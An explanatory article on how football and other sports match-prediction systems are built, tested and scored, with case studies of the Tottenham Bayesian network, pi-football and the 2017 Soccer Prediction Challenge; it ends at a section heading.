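# Predicting game outcomes from large sports datasets: how systems are built, how they are tested, and why they overfit to past seasons

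## How game-prediction systems are built and tested

A game-prediction system is a computer program that uses records of past sports matches to estimate the probabilities of results in future ones. Bookmakers use these systems to set odds, bettors to look for odds that are too generous, and coaches and analysts to see which parts of play are associated with winning. For a football match, the output is usually the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, which add up to one. Baseball and basketball games almost never end in a draw, so one probability is enough, while a horse race needs one for each runner.

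Statisticians worked on the problem first, often by modelling how many goals each side would score. Machine learning, in which a program works out its own settings from examples, reached team sports in the 1990s. *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results* (Bunker and Susnjak, 2022) reviews 31 such studies. In the earliest, from 1996, a neural network (a model made of many linked weighted sums) was trained on a few weeks of American football and then picked 11 of the 14 winners in one later week. A single different result would have changed its accuracy by seven percentage points. Datasets are now much larger. The Open International Soccer Database, a free public file, holds 216,743 matches from 52 leagues. Bunker and Susnjak nevertheless concluded that choosing good inputs seems to matter more than having many matches.

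A system that describes past seasons well may still fail in the next one. It may have fitted coincidences, its test may have used information from after the match, or the sport may have changed. Even a system that avoids these problems may add no information beyond bookmakers' published odds. Following one match through the process is the easiest way to see where each problem arises.

### From past results to a rating

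Game-prediction systems start from a table with one row per match, listing the league, season, date, two teams and score. This table needs to be checked for errors. Tsokos, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches*, checked more than 200,000 results and found a Venezuelan season entered twice, 26 Norwegian matches dated a year late, and a Moroccan match dated February instead of August. Wrong dates are especially harmful because every later step depends on the order of the matches.

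The program uses this table to compute features, the inputs to the model. Tsokos and colleagues give an invented example of a team that opens its season with three home matches and wins the first two, 2–0 and 2–1. Before the third match, its features include six points, a goal difference of plus three, an average of two goals scored and half a goal conceded per match, five days of rest, and 72 points in the previous season. All of these numbers come from earlier matches, so the third match's 0–0 result enters the features only from the fourth match onwards.

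Points and goals take no account of how strong the opponents were. A rating does. The best-known rating system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess, in which each team has a single number, usually 1,500 at the start, that moves after every match according to how surprising the result was. Suppose the home team in the third match has a rating of 1,600 and the visitors 1,550. Rezaei and Samadi (2026), in *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, add 100 points for playing at home, which makes the home team's lead d = 1,600 + 100 − 1,550 = 150. The home team's expected score is then

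E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) = 0.703

and after the match its rating changes by

K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Rezaei and Samadi use K = 20 for ordinary matches and 60 for the World Cup finals. With K = 20 the goalless draw changes the home rating by 20 × (0.5 − 0.703) = −4.1 points, to 1,595.9, and the visitors gain the same amount and move to 1,554.1. The home team loses points for a draw because its rating and its home ground pointed to something better. A one-goal win would have brought it 5.9 points, and a two-goal win half as much again.

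The choice of K is a compromise. Bunker, Yeung and Fujii (2024) explain in *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* that a large K makes ratings jump about from match to match, while a small K makes them adjust too slowly when a team has really improved.

The expected score of 0.703 counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the probability of a home win. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the two are equal only when a match has two possible results. It also shows that, with two outcomes and the curve given above, Elo's rule amounts to fitting a statistical model one match at a time, so the ratings are estimates and contain errors. Szczecinski examined six years of the FIFA men's ranking, which uses an Elo rule, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not yet settled. Most football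 systems therefore use the rating as one of several features in a second model, which estimates the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win.

### From features to probabilities

Logistic regression gives each outcome a score that is a weighted sum of the features, then converts the scores into probabilities. Rezaei and Samadi fitted such a model to 20,775 international matches, with the difference in ratings as the main feature. They fix the score of a home win at zero. At an ordinary home ground, the score of a draw is −0.593 − 0.00328 × (rating difference), and that of an away win is −0.778 − 0.00629 × (rating difference). The constants already include home advantage, so the rating difference for the example match is 50, and the scores are −0.757 for the draw and −1.093 for the away win. Raising the number e to each of the three scores gives 1, 0.469 and 0.335. Dividing these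 by their sum gives probabilities of 0.55 for the home win, 0.26 for the draw and 0.19 for the away win. The weights come from international football, so for a league match they are only an illustration. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that give the highest probability to the results that actually occurred. The method is easy to inspect but inflexible, because each extra rating point multiplies the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities by the same factor, whatever the other features are, unless the developer adds a term for the combination.

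Gradient-boosted trees replace the weighted sum with a long series of small corrections. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rating difference exceeds 40 and whether the visitors had fewer than four days of rest. Each path through the questions ends in a number to add to an outcome's score. Every score starts at zero, and the procedure adds a tree that reduces the errors on the training matches, then a second tree that reduces the remaining errors, and so on. Rezaei and Samadi ran 400 rounds, allowed each tree at most 16 end points, and scaled every correction down to a twentieth to limit each tree's influence. The final scores become probabilities in the same way as in logistic regression. Trees can pick up patterns that depend on a combination of features, for example that rest matters when the teams are closely matched and hardly at all otherwise. With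 thousands of end points to adjust, they can just as easily pick up coincidences. When Rezaei and Samadi tried both methods on the 128 matches of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, a logistic regression with eight features picked the right outcome 67 times and the boosted trees 68 times, a difference too small to justify preferring either method.

A third approach forecasts goals instead of results. For a match between Spain and Morocco on neutral ground, with Spain 200 rating points ahead, Rezaei and Samadi's goal model predicts an average of 1.68 goals for Spain and 0.89 for Morocco. It treats the two goal counts as independent and gives each a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events. Adding up the probabilities of the scorelines for each result gives 63.1% for a Spanish win, 22.6% for a draw and 14.3% for a Moroccan win. Their logistic regression gives 61.4%, 22.9%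 and 15.7% for the same match.

### Expert systems and learned models

Unlike these models, which get their numbers from results, an expert system reaches conclusions from knowledge that a human specialist supplies, as rules or as a network of causes. A specialist might state, for instance, that a team loses a fifth of its attacking strength when a certain striker is injured, and the program would apply that figure whenever the striker is missing. Such a system can work with very few matches and can use facts that no results table contains, but its accuracy depends on the specialist, and it does not improve until somebody revises it. Bunker and Susnjak left knowledge-based systems out of their review of machine learning. Some sports papers now also use the term "expert system" for learned models.

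Personal judgement gets into learned models too. Tsokos and colleagues needed a previous-season record for newly promoted teams, so they used their own judgement to assign 15 points and a goal difference of minus 35. Modellers often choose Elo's K by judgement as well. More judgement does not always help. Bunker and colleagues describe a comparison on 96 Champions League matches in which features picked by experts did no better than a basic set.

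### Overfitting, leakage and drift

Developers normally divide their matches into three groups. They use the training matches to fit the weights or trees, and the validation matches to choose settings that fitting doesn't determine, such as the value of K, the number of trees or the list of features. They use the test matches only once, to calculate the final score. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a guide written mainly for medical researchers, would reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in development. Once a developer has used a score to choose between two models, that score is no longer a fair estimate of future performance.

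Overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training or validation matches that do not recur in new ones. Suppose an analyst invents 100 rules for picking basketball winners, all no better than a coin toss, and tests each on the same 20 validation games. On average, two of the rules will pick at least 15 winners by luck. If the analyst keeps one of those two, it will have a record of 75% or more but can be expected to get only 50% right next month. The record is misleading, even though the data and arithmetic are correct, because the analyst used the same 20 games to choose the rule and to judge it.

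Leakage occurs when a forecast is built or tested with information that would not have been available before the match. For example, a football team that has won its first two matches has six points. If it draws its third, the league table downloaded after that round will show seven. A developer who joins that table to the third round's matches gives the model a feature that reveals part of the result, because seven points from three matches means two wins and a draw. Baygin and colleagues describe leaks that are harder to spot, in which developers use the whole dataset to rescale features or select the most promising ones before dividing it into training and test sets. They stress that scores can be inflated this way without misconduct or a defective model.

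Drift is a change in the sport itself that makes patterns from past seasons out of date, even if a model learned them correctly. For example, a Champions League model might have correctly learned that strong teams tend to do worse in their last group match, because some of them have already qualified and rest their best players. In 2024 the organisers replaced the groups with one large table of all the clubs, so that pattern may now make the model's predictions less accurate.

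Overfitting, drift and leakage affect predictions in different ways. An overfitted model does worse on any matches it was not trained on, including those from the same seasons as its training data. Drift makes predictions worse only in later seasons. Leakage can produce an excellent test score, but the system does worse when it is run before a real match, because the leaked information does not yet exist. Poor results in a new season are not enough to show which fault caused them.

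### Keeping later matches out of the training data

Cross-validation is a common way to get more use out of a limited dataset. The developer shuffles the matches, splits them into five or ten equal parts, trains the model on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Every match then gets a forecast from a model that did not train on it. The procedure suits independent cases, but matches happen in order and are linked by the teams that play them.

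With five-fold shuffled cross-validation, about four fifths of the matches played after an August match end up in the training data used to predict it. If the home team goes on to lose most of its games that season, a model that estimates a separate strength for each team will already reflect those losses when it predicts the August result. The problem is smaller when every feature uses only earlier matches and the model has no team-specific terms, but later seasons still affect the weight given to, say, home advantage. Bunker and Susnjak found this mistake in a number of the studies they reviewed. As a rough check, Bunker and colleagues suggest being suspicious of accuracy above 80%, because most studies that predict football wins, draws and losses report 45% to 55%. They cite one study that reached 99.56% with a decision tree and shuffled cross-validation. Shuffling alone is unlikely to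 produce such a high figure, and a feature that reveals the score seems a likelier cause.

A walk-forward test evaluates a model in chronological order. The developer fits the model on matches up to some date, forecasts the next batch, adds those results to the training data, refits, and repeats. A study of the Italian league, *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), uses a strict version of this procedure. It forecasts one fortnight at a time and refits the model before the next. It chooses the settings that fitting does not determine using the 2,280 matches from 2013–14 to 2018–19, then tests the model once on the 2,660 matches of the following seven seasons.

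Models can also be tested on longer batches of matches. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, Csurilla and Csató (2026) forecast European club matches a whole season ahead, using coefficients from all earlier seasons and team ratings frozen on 1 September. Tsokos and colleagues were preparing for a contest on matches in early April, so they trained on everything before April in each year of their data and forecast the first week of that month. For the final year, 2017, they used a week in March instead. Excluding the simplest baseline, the models' errors in these tests had a correlation of 0.973 with their errors in the contest. That is encouraging, though it is based on only nine models, most of them closely related, and 206 contest matches.

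A model can score lower in a walk-forward test than in a shuffled test even if the shuffled test has no leakage, because the early walk-forward rounds have less data to train on. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 datasets from many fields, therefore adds a control that shuffles the data but uses training samples of the same growing sizes. It counts only the gap between the control and the walk-forward score as an effect of time. On 92 sets of currency prices, where the past should not help predict the future, the shuffled and walk-forward tests agreed, as they should if the method works.

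Walk-forward testing does not catch a feature that already contains the result, like the seven points in the league table. It is also a backtest, a simulation on matches whose results are known, and a developer who has followed the sport for years may design the model around those results. Only a prospective test, with forecasts recorded before the matches are played, rules that out.

### Scoring a forecast

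Suppose a system's forecast for the example match, in rounder numbers, is 0.55 for a home win, 0.25 for a draw and 0.20 for an away win. Four measures are commonly used to score such a forecast.

Accuracy is the share of matches in which the outcome the system gave the highest probability occurred. In this forecast that outcome is a home win, and it counts the same whether the system gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. A draw is rarely the most likely outcome, so accuracy is also a very poor measure of how well a system judges draws.

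The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the three predicted probabilities and the actual result, which is coded as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. After a home win, it is (0.55 − 1)² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.305. This version ranges from 0 to 2, but some authors divide by the number of outcomes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

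Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. How the remaining probability was divided among the other outcomes does not affect it. If a draw is given a probability of 0.25 and occurs, the log loss is −ln(0.25) = 1.386. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when an outcome given a probability of zero occurs. Papers that use logarithms to base 2 report figures about 1.44 times as large.

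The ranked probability score, or RPS, treats the outcomes as a sequence, with the draw between the two wins. It compares running totals. For three outcomes,

RPS = ½ × [(H − h)² + (H + D − h − d)²]

where H and D are the forecast probabilities of a home win and a draw, and h and d are 1 or 0 according to whether each occurred. After an away win both h and d are zero, so the score is ½ × (0.55² + 0.80²) = 0.471.

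| Result | Pick correct? | Brier score | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | yes | 0.305 | 0.598 | 0.121 |
| Draw | no | 0.905 | 1.386 | 0.171 |
| Away win | no | 1.005 | 1.609 | 0.471 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. On the Brier score and log loss, the forecast does nearly as badly for a draw as for an away win. On the RPS, its score for a draw is close to its score for a home win, because the RPS counts a forecast that favours the home side as less wrong about a draw than about a defeat. Many football researchers prefer the RPS for that reason, though some dispute that a forecast should get credit for favouring an outcome close to the actual one.

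All three are strictly proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best average result only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. Forecasting these probabilities gives an average RPS of 0.204 and an average log loss of 0.997. An overconfident forecast of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 has the same accuracy but worse average scores, at 0.229 and 1.093. Because match results are uncertain, even a perfect forecaster would average an RPS of 0.204 on matches like this one, so an average of about 0.20 in football does not indicate a weak model.

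Averages can hide what kind of mistake a system makes, so analysts also check calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An analyst takes all the matches in which a system gave the home team about a 55% chance and counts the home wins. If the home team won 55% of them, the system is well calibrated at that level. A forecaster who gave the home team a 75% chance in those matches would fail the check. The check needs many matches, because over 100 of them luck alone typically moves the observed share by five percentage points in either direction.

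Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the overall frequencies towards certainty. A system that gave every match the same long-run frequencies could be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one match from another. Sharpness is useful only if the forecasts stay calibrated. It is easy to make every forecast bolder, but doing so can ruin calibration, as the example of overconfident forecasts shows.

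### The base rate and the bookmaker's price

A model's score means little without something to compare it with. The lowest standard is the base rate, or how often each outcome occurs overall. In one set of 2,756 international matches that Rezaei and Samadi used, 47.2% were home wins, 23.8% were draws and 29.0% were away wins. Anyone could predict those same probabilities for every match without knowing who is playing, so a model that can't beat them has learned nothing useful about the teams. Csurilla and Csató recalculate the frequencies before each season from earlier seasons only, so the benchmark, like the models, uses only past results.

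Comparing a forecast with the base rate takes many matches, because a single match can favour the cruder forecast and two accepted scoring rules can disagree about which did better. On the goalless draw, the base rate has a better RPS than the example forecast (0.153 against 0.171) but a worse log loss (1.435 against 1.386). Even over many matches the differences are small. In trial runs by Tsokos and colleagues, a model that used only home advantage had an average RPS of 0.224, and their best model, which used information about the teams, improved on that by 0.017, reaching 0.207.

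Bookmakers' odds are the usual upper benchmark for a prediction system. Decimal odds are the total returned on a winning one-pound bet, including the stake. Suppose the odds on the example match are 1.80 for the home team, 3.75 for the draw and 4.75 for the visitors. The inverse of each gives a first estimate of its probability, which is 0.556, 0.267 and 0.211 respectively. These add up to 1.033 rather than 1 because the bookmaker keeps a margin by paying slightly less than fair odds. Dividing each estimate by 1.033 removes the margin and gives probabilities of about 0.538, 0.258 and 0.204. This method assumes that the margin is spread proportionally across the three outcomes, while others, such as Shin's, divide it differently.

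Prices are hard to beat. The standard explanation, given in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026), is that they pool large amounts of public and private information. Bunker and colleagues assume that bookmakers start from their own models and adjust them for the money customers bet, and they note that odds also reflect expert knowledge and player availability. The closing price, the last one before the match starts, has had the most time to incorporate this information. It serves as a benchmark, but a model could in principle do better.

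Odds are also an excellent feature, and a system meant only to forecast well has good reason to include them. Bunker and colleagues advise against using them in a system meant to beat the bookmaker. A backtest leaks future information if it uses closing odds to simulate bets placed two days earlier.

A forecast can be better than the bookmaker's and still not make money. The example system estimates the probability of a home win at 0.55, compared with 0.538 from the bookmaker's odds after removing the margin. But even if 0.55 is correct, a £1 bet on the home team at odds of 1.80 returns an average of 0.55 × 1.80 = £0.99. The bet is profitable on average only if the probability of a home win exceeds 0.556.

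## Tottenham Hotspur in the 1990s: an expert's model against models learned from data

At the start of the 1995–96 season, an expert on Tottenham Hotspur helped to build a model of the team's results, almost entirely from personal judgement. About ten years later, *Predicting football results using Bayesian nets and other machine learning techniques* (Joseph, Fenton and Neil, 2006) compared it with four models learned from the club's matches. The expert's model was clearly the most accurate. The study covers only 76 matches, but it is still cited because few others have compared a true expert system with learned models on the same matches.

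According to cs4fn, a popular computing magazine from Queen Mary, University of London, the work that led to the method began in 1995, when Fenton and Neil were trying to predict how many bugs remained in unfinished software.

### How a Bayesian network works

The expert's model was a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item, or node, has a table of probabilities. Each node is a variable, such as whether a striker plays. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. A node's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

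Suppose a team's chance of winning depends on whether its striker plays and whether the opponent is weak or strong. The striker plays in 80% of matches, whoever the opponent is. Against a weak opponent the team wins 60% of the time with the striker and 45% without. Against a strong one the figures are 35% and 20%. If the opponent is weak and nobody yet knows whether the striker is fit, the chance of a win is

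0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.57

When the team sheet shows that the striker is out, the probability of beating a weak opponent drops to 0.45. The network can also be used to reason from the result back to the lineup. Someone who knows only that the team beat a weak opponent can calculate the probability that the striker played as 0.48 / 0.57 = 0.84, slightly more than the original 0.80. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives Bayesian networks their name.

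In general, the probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

where the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. A missing arrow is therefore a claim that one thing does not directly affect another, and every such claim reduces the number of probabilities that somebody has to supply.

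A network's arrows and probabilities can come from different sources. *Decoding the mechanisms of the Hattrick football manager game* (2025), a study of an online game in which players run imaginary clubs, compares seven networks learned entirely from data with three that draw on knowledge of the game. One of the three takes its probabilities from data, another from expert knowledge and the third from both. In the Tottenham network, the expert set both the arrows and the probabilities.

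### The expert's network

The network had six inputs. Three recorded whether Sheringham, Anderton and Armstrong were each playing, and the fourth recorded whether Wilson was playing in midfield. The fifth was the quality of the opposing team (high, medium or low), and the sixth was whether Tottenham were at home. The expert placed three more nodes, each with low, medium and high levels, between these inputs and the result (win, draw or defeat). "Attack" was the quality of Tottenham's attacking players, "Spurs quality" was the quality of the whole team, and "Performance" was how well the team would play given its own quality and the opponent's.

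The intermediate nodes made the expert's task manageable. The six inputs have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations, more than the number of matches in two seasons, and nobody has a separate opinion about each. Suppose that the three named players determine Attack, that Attack and Wilson's position determine Spurs quality, that quality and the opponent determine Performance, and that Performance and the venue determine the result. The four tables then have 8, 6, 9 and 6 rows, 29 in all, and a knowledgeable supporter could fill in each row by judging, for example, how good the attack is without Sheringham.

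### The learned models and the test

Joseph and colleagues compared the network with four learned models:

- a decision tree
- naive Bayes, a simple Bayesian network in which the features are independent of one another once the result is known
- a Bayesian network with arrows and probabilities both learned from the matches
- a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the three most similar past matches and lets them vote on the result

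Each learned model was tested twice, once with the expert's six features and once with 30 features that a non-expert might have chosen: the venue, the quality of the opponent, and whether each of 28 Tottenham players started.

Joseph and colleagues used Tottenham's 38 league matches from each of the 1995–96 and 1996–97 seasons. They split each season, in date order, into three blocks of ten matches and a final block of eight, and tested the models only on matches that came directly after the training matches. Within a season, they trained the models on the first block and tested them on the other 28 matches, then trained on the first two blocks and tested on the last 18, then trained on the first three and tested on the last 8. Six more tests crossed from one season into the next. They scored the models on accuracy, and a network that gave two outcomes the same highest probability got no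 credit for either.

The expert's network predicted 59.2% of results correctly, averaged over the two sets of tests within a season and the set that crossed seasons. The best learned model, naive Bayes with 30 features, averaged 38.8%, barely better than the 38.5% achieved by always predicting the most common result in the training matches. The worst, the decision tree with the same features, averaged 30.2%.

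These averages count many matches more than once. The expert's network never learns, so it gives a match the same forecast in every test. Its scores of 50% in the tests within 1995–96, 59% in those within 1996–97 and 68% across seasons differ only because of which matches the tests include and how often. The second block of 1996–97, in which it got nine of ten matches right, appears in four of the six cross-season tests, while the last block, in which it got three of eight, appears in one. If each match is counted once, the network was right in 45 of 76, also 59.2%.

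### From one season to the next

In the test that is easiest to interpret, the models were trained on the full 1995–96 season and tested on all of 1996–97. The table gives the number of correct predictions out of 38. The first column shows how well each model fitted the season it was trained on.

| Model | 1995–96, 30 features | 1996–97, 30 features | 1996–97, expert's features |
|---|---|---|---|
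| Most common result | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Decision tree | 28 | 8 | 22 |
| Naive Bayes | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| Learned Bayesian network | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Nearest neighbours | 37 | 15 | 14 |
| Expert's network | 20 (own features) | – | 25 |

The nearest-neighbour model got 37 of 38 matches right in its training season because each match's nearest neighbour was usually itself. A year later it got 15 right. The decision tree fell from 28 to 8, fewer than the 13 or so expected from picking among three results at random. Its first split was on whether a player named Dozzell had started, and further splits were on other individual players. With 30 features and 38 matches, some players will have been present for a run of good results by chance.

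Tottenham's most common result also changed, from a win in 1995–96 to a defeat in 1996–97, so drift could explain part of the fall in accuracy. However, the tree did almost as badly when it was trained and tested within a single season. It got 16 of 54 forecasts right in 1995–96 and 19 of 54 in 1996–97, which suggests that overfitting was the larger problem.

The learned Bayesian network's number of correct forecasts fell much less, from 21 in the first season to 20 in the second. In its 30-feature version, the only arrow into the result came from the quality of the opponent, so the players had no effect on its forecasts. Strong opponents are hard to beat in any season, whoever plays for Tottenham.

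A feature for a named player is useful only if the player appears in some matches and misses others. Once the player leaves, the feature has the same value in every match, and a new signing has no feature at all. The same problem arises with a player who never misses a game. Sheringham played every league match in 1995–96, so no model trained on that season alone could estimate how Tottenham would do without him. There was also little variation for Armstrong, who missed one match, Anderton, who played only six, and Wilson, who was in midfield for three.

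The expert had watched the team and knew the other players, and so could answer some questions that matter for the next match but can't be answered from the records. This is a good argument for using expert knowledge when there is little data. But the expert's network also depended on named players, and it became useless when they left. Joseph and colleagues suggested rating each player's quality on a three-point scale instead, and keeping general nodes such as the quality of the attack and the defence, so that a network could still be used after the squad changed.

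### How much 76 matches can establish

The network predicted 45 of 76 matches correctly, a sample small enough that its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 70%. Even 48% is better than the 45% from always predicting each season's most common result, chosen in hindsight, so the expert probably did know something useful. The network's advantage over the learned models is less certain. In the test from one season to the next, it got 25 of 38 matches right, while a decision tree with the expert's six features got 22, a difference that could easily be chance. With 30 features, the same tree got only 8 right. For that model, most of the benefit came from the expert's choice of features, and the expert's probabilities added little that the test could detect. The other learned models gained hardly anything from the shorter list.

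The learned models were also weak baselines. Some were trained on eight or ten matches, and all but one used mainly default settings. Data were scarce partly because the study left out matches between other English clubs. There were hundreds of these each season, and a model could have learned about home advantage and the strength of opponents from them. Joseph and colleagues did not compare the network with bookmakers' odds, and they scored it on accuracy alone.

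The expert's ratings of opponents may also have leaked later results into the models. The ratings closely matched the final league table, with the top six teams high, the next eight medium and the bottom six low. Joseph and colleagues took this as a sign that the ratings were accurate, but they calculated the forecasts in retrospect and did not say when the expert had rated each opponent. Any hindsight in the ratings would have helped every model that used them.

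The choice of one club and one expert is harder to allow for. A supporter who follows a team closely may know far more about it than about the other nineteen teams, and nobody knows how many similar networks other supporters built in 1995 and never wrote up. *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Results in Team Sport* (2019), a review, concludes from the study that expert knowledge can give strong performance, especially with small samples. This is reasonable as a possibility, but the Champions League comparison described by Bunker and colleagues shows that it is not a general rule.

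### Greyhounds and FRES

In an earlier experiment, experts had done worse than models learned from data. Chen, Buntin Rinde and colleagues (1994), in *Expert prediction, symbolic learning, and neural networks*, compared three greyhound-racing experts with a decision tree and a neural network. Each race had eight dogs and about 50 variables describing their past performances. According to Schumaker's *Data Mining the Harness Track and Predicting Outcomes*, the models used ten features over each dog's last seven races, trained on 1,600 cases, and were tested with $2 bets on any dog they predicted would win in 100 races at a track in Tucson, Arizona.

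| Forecaster | Correct picks | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 34% | +$69.20 |
| Neural network | 20% | +$124.80 |
| Human experts | 18% | −$67.60 |

A dog picked at random would win 12.5% of the time. The neural network was barely more accurate than the experts but made much more money, reportedly because it found winners at long odds. Such profits depend on very few races. A winner at 30 to 1 earns $60 on a $2 bet, so two such winners would account for nearly all of the network's profit. In a later study that Schumaker also describes, a neural network with 18 features was right 24.9% of the time over 100 races at another track and lost $6.60 on bets to win.

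The greyhound models that beat the experts also relied on their knowledge. In *Man v Machine*, Lyons (2016) explains that Chen and colleagues asked specialists which ten variables mattered most, because the algorithms could not cope with noisy data. As with the Tottenham decision tree, specialists may be more useful for choosing features than for weighing them, although the evidence is thin, with 100 races in one experiment and 38 matches in the other.

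Min, Kim and colleagues used expert knowledge differently in their 2008 paper, *A compound framework for sports results prediction*. The main parts of their program, FRES (Football Result Expert System), are a set of rules and a Bayesian network. They reasoned that although chance plays a large part in matches, rules can approximate a team's strategy. For example, a rule might make a team attack more when it is a goal down late in the match. FRES also models a match as a series of stages, so strategy can change during play. By contrast, most earlier systems relied mainly on past scores, according to a summary by the researcher Kendall.

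Rules like these could apply to teams that have hardly played each other, which is useful for international tournaments. They also contain many assumptions, too many to test individually with a few matches. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2012) wrote in *pi-football* that FRES appeared to give reasonable World Cup forecasts.

### pi-football: adding judgement to data

Later papers, including *Towards Smart Data* (2017), cite the Tottenham study as evidence for combining expert judgement with data, but the study's expert network used none of the training matches. The pi-football model of Constantinou and colleagues did combine the two. It forecast all 380 English Premier League matches of 2010–11, and its developers published each forecast online before the match started. This made the test prospective, which is important when a person supplies some of the inputs, because knowing the result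 could influence that person's judgement.

pi-football avoids the problem of named players by describing teams only by their strength. It places each team in one of 14 classes according to its points in a season, mostly in steps of five. To forecast a match between a class 4 team at home and a class 9 team, it looks at what happened when teams of those classes met in 6,244 matches from 1993–94 to 2009–10. The clubs' own past meetings do not matter, and a promoted team can borrow the record of others like it. One flaw is that the classes for past seasons come from final points totals, which include the result of the match itself. This makes strength look slightly more decisive in the historical data than it really is.

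The first part of the model estimates each team's current strength. Before Manchester City played Manchester United in November 2010, the model combined City's points totals from the previous five seasons (43, 42, 55, 50 and 67) with the 20 points from their first 11 matches of the new season. Older seasons count for less because the model treats them as more uncertain, adding a variance of 9 to the latest total and tripling this for each season further back. The expert could also enter an opinion, and rated City as a 72-point team. The combined estimate was 69 points for City and, by the same method, 81 for United. The model then used historical matches to convert these estimates into probabilities of 36.6% for a City win, 27.8% for a draw and 35.5% for a United win.

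Three further parts adjust these probabilities, largely on the expert's judgement. The first compares the teams' recent form and the availability of important players. The second covers motivation, team spirit and the manager's situation. The third estimates fatigue from the difficulty of the last match, the days of rest since then and players' appearances for national teams. Each produces a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 favours neither side and lower values favour the home team. For the Manchester match, which ended in a draw, the adjustments raised City's chance of winning to 39.9% and reduced United's to 31.4%.

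Constantinou and colleagues used the ranked probability score to compare the forecasts with bookmakers' average odds, after removing the margin. Without the three adjustments, the model was significantly worse than the bookmakers (p = 0.0023). With the adjustments, it was still worse, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.13). They concluded that judgement had made the model as accurate as the bookmakers.

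That conclusion is a little too strong. A non-significant difference over 380 matches does not mean that two forecasters are equally good, and the two tests do not directly measure whether the adjusted forecasts beat the unadjusted ones. The model also contained some judgement before the three adjustments, as the 72 points for City show, so the comparison measures only what those adjustments added.

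The expert's adjustments changed the ranked probability score by at least 0.1 in 17 matches, improving it in 11 and worsening it in 6. When Blackpool visited Liverpool in October 2010, judgement cut Liverpool's chance of winning from 83% to 65%. Blackpool won, so the adjustment reduced the model's error from 0.82 to 0.66. When Fulham visited Manchester United the following April, judgement cut United's chance from 76% to 40%. United won, so the adjustment raised the error from 0.03 to 0.19. If each adjustment were as likely to hurt as to help, at least 11 of 17 would still help about one time in six. Eight of the ten largest adjustments helped, which is more encouraging.

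Constantinou and colleagues also simulated £1 bets whenever the model's probability was at least five percentage points higher than the one implied by the odds. At the best odds available, 169 bets made a profit of £14.19, or 8.4% of the money staked. At average odds, 109 bets made £3.13. Winning bets paid about £2.95 each on average, so one different result could have removed nearly all of that profit. Raising the threshold from five points to seven turned the 2.9% profit at average odds into a 4.6% loss. The forecasts were made before the matches, but a single season was too short to show whether the profit would last.

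*Profiting from an inefficient association football gambling market* (Constantinou, Fenton and Neil, 2013) describes a model for the next season that needed fewer judgements from the expert. It used one opinion about player availability instead of separate opinions about the first, second and third most important players and the rest of the team, and it merged fatigue and psychology into one part. The expert's judgements now changed the estimate of a team's strength, and the model used historical matches to convert that estimate into probabilities. Betting at the best odds on the outcome with the largest advantage, however small, made 4.0% with the new model in 2011–12, compared with 1.5% with the old one in 2010–11. With the five-point threshold, the new model's return was 6.0% and the old one's was 8.4%. Because the two models forecast different seasons, these returns cannot show whether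 the simpler set of opinions was better.

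## The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge: one shared test for many models

Researchers tested the Tottenham network and pi-football on different matches and with different measures, so the results don't show which approach forecasts better. A 2017 contest avoided this problem by giving every entrant the same past results, having them forecast the same future matches and scoring them by the same measure. Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues organised the contest to find out how well anyone can predict football from the results of earlier matches alone, and they describe it in *The Open International Soccer Database for machine learning* (2018).

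### The database and the rules

The Open International Soccer Database contains 216,743 league matches played in 35 countries between March 2000 and March 2017. Of these, 40,068 come from five English divisions and 722 from New Zealand. Each record gives the season, league, date, home team, away team and goals scored by each side, along with the goal difference and outcome, which are calculated from the goals.

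The database has no shots, cards, line-ups, injuries or betting odds, and it leaves out cup matches and internationals. Dubitzky and colleagues deliberately kept it simple because anyone forecasting next weekend's matches has less than a week to add the latest results and refit a model, and detailed data for most leagues do not appear in time. Scores alone are a limited basis for a forecast because football matches are close. Nearly 87% of those in the database ended in a draw or a win by one or two goals, so a deflection or a penalty could easily have changed the result.

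The organisers released most of the data in January 2017. On 22 March they added the latest results and published the list of matches to forecast. Entrants had until midnight on 30 March to submit three probabilities for each match, and the first matches kicked off the next day. The organisers scheduled the challenge around a break for World Cup qualifiers, when many leagues stopped playing, and left out leagues that played on. No team appeared twice. They had planned to use 223 matches, but postponements left 206, from 26 leagues. The entry with the lowest average ranked probability score (RPS) won.

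Entrants could train their models only on the database. The test was prospective because nobody knew the results at the deadline. The organisers could therefore fairly submit their own forecasts, although these did not count in the competition.

### Pi-ratings and the winning entry

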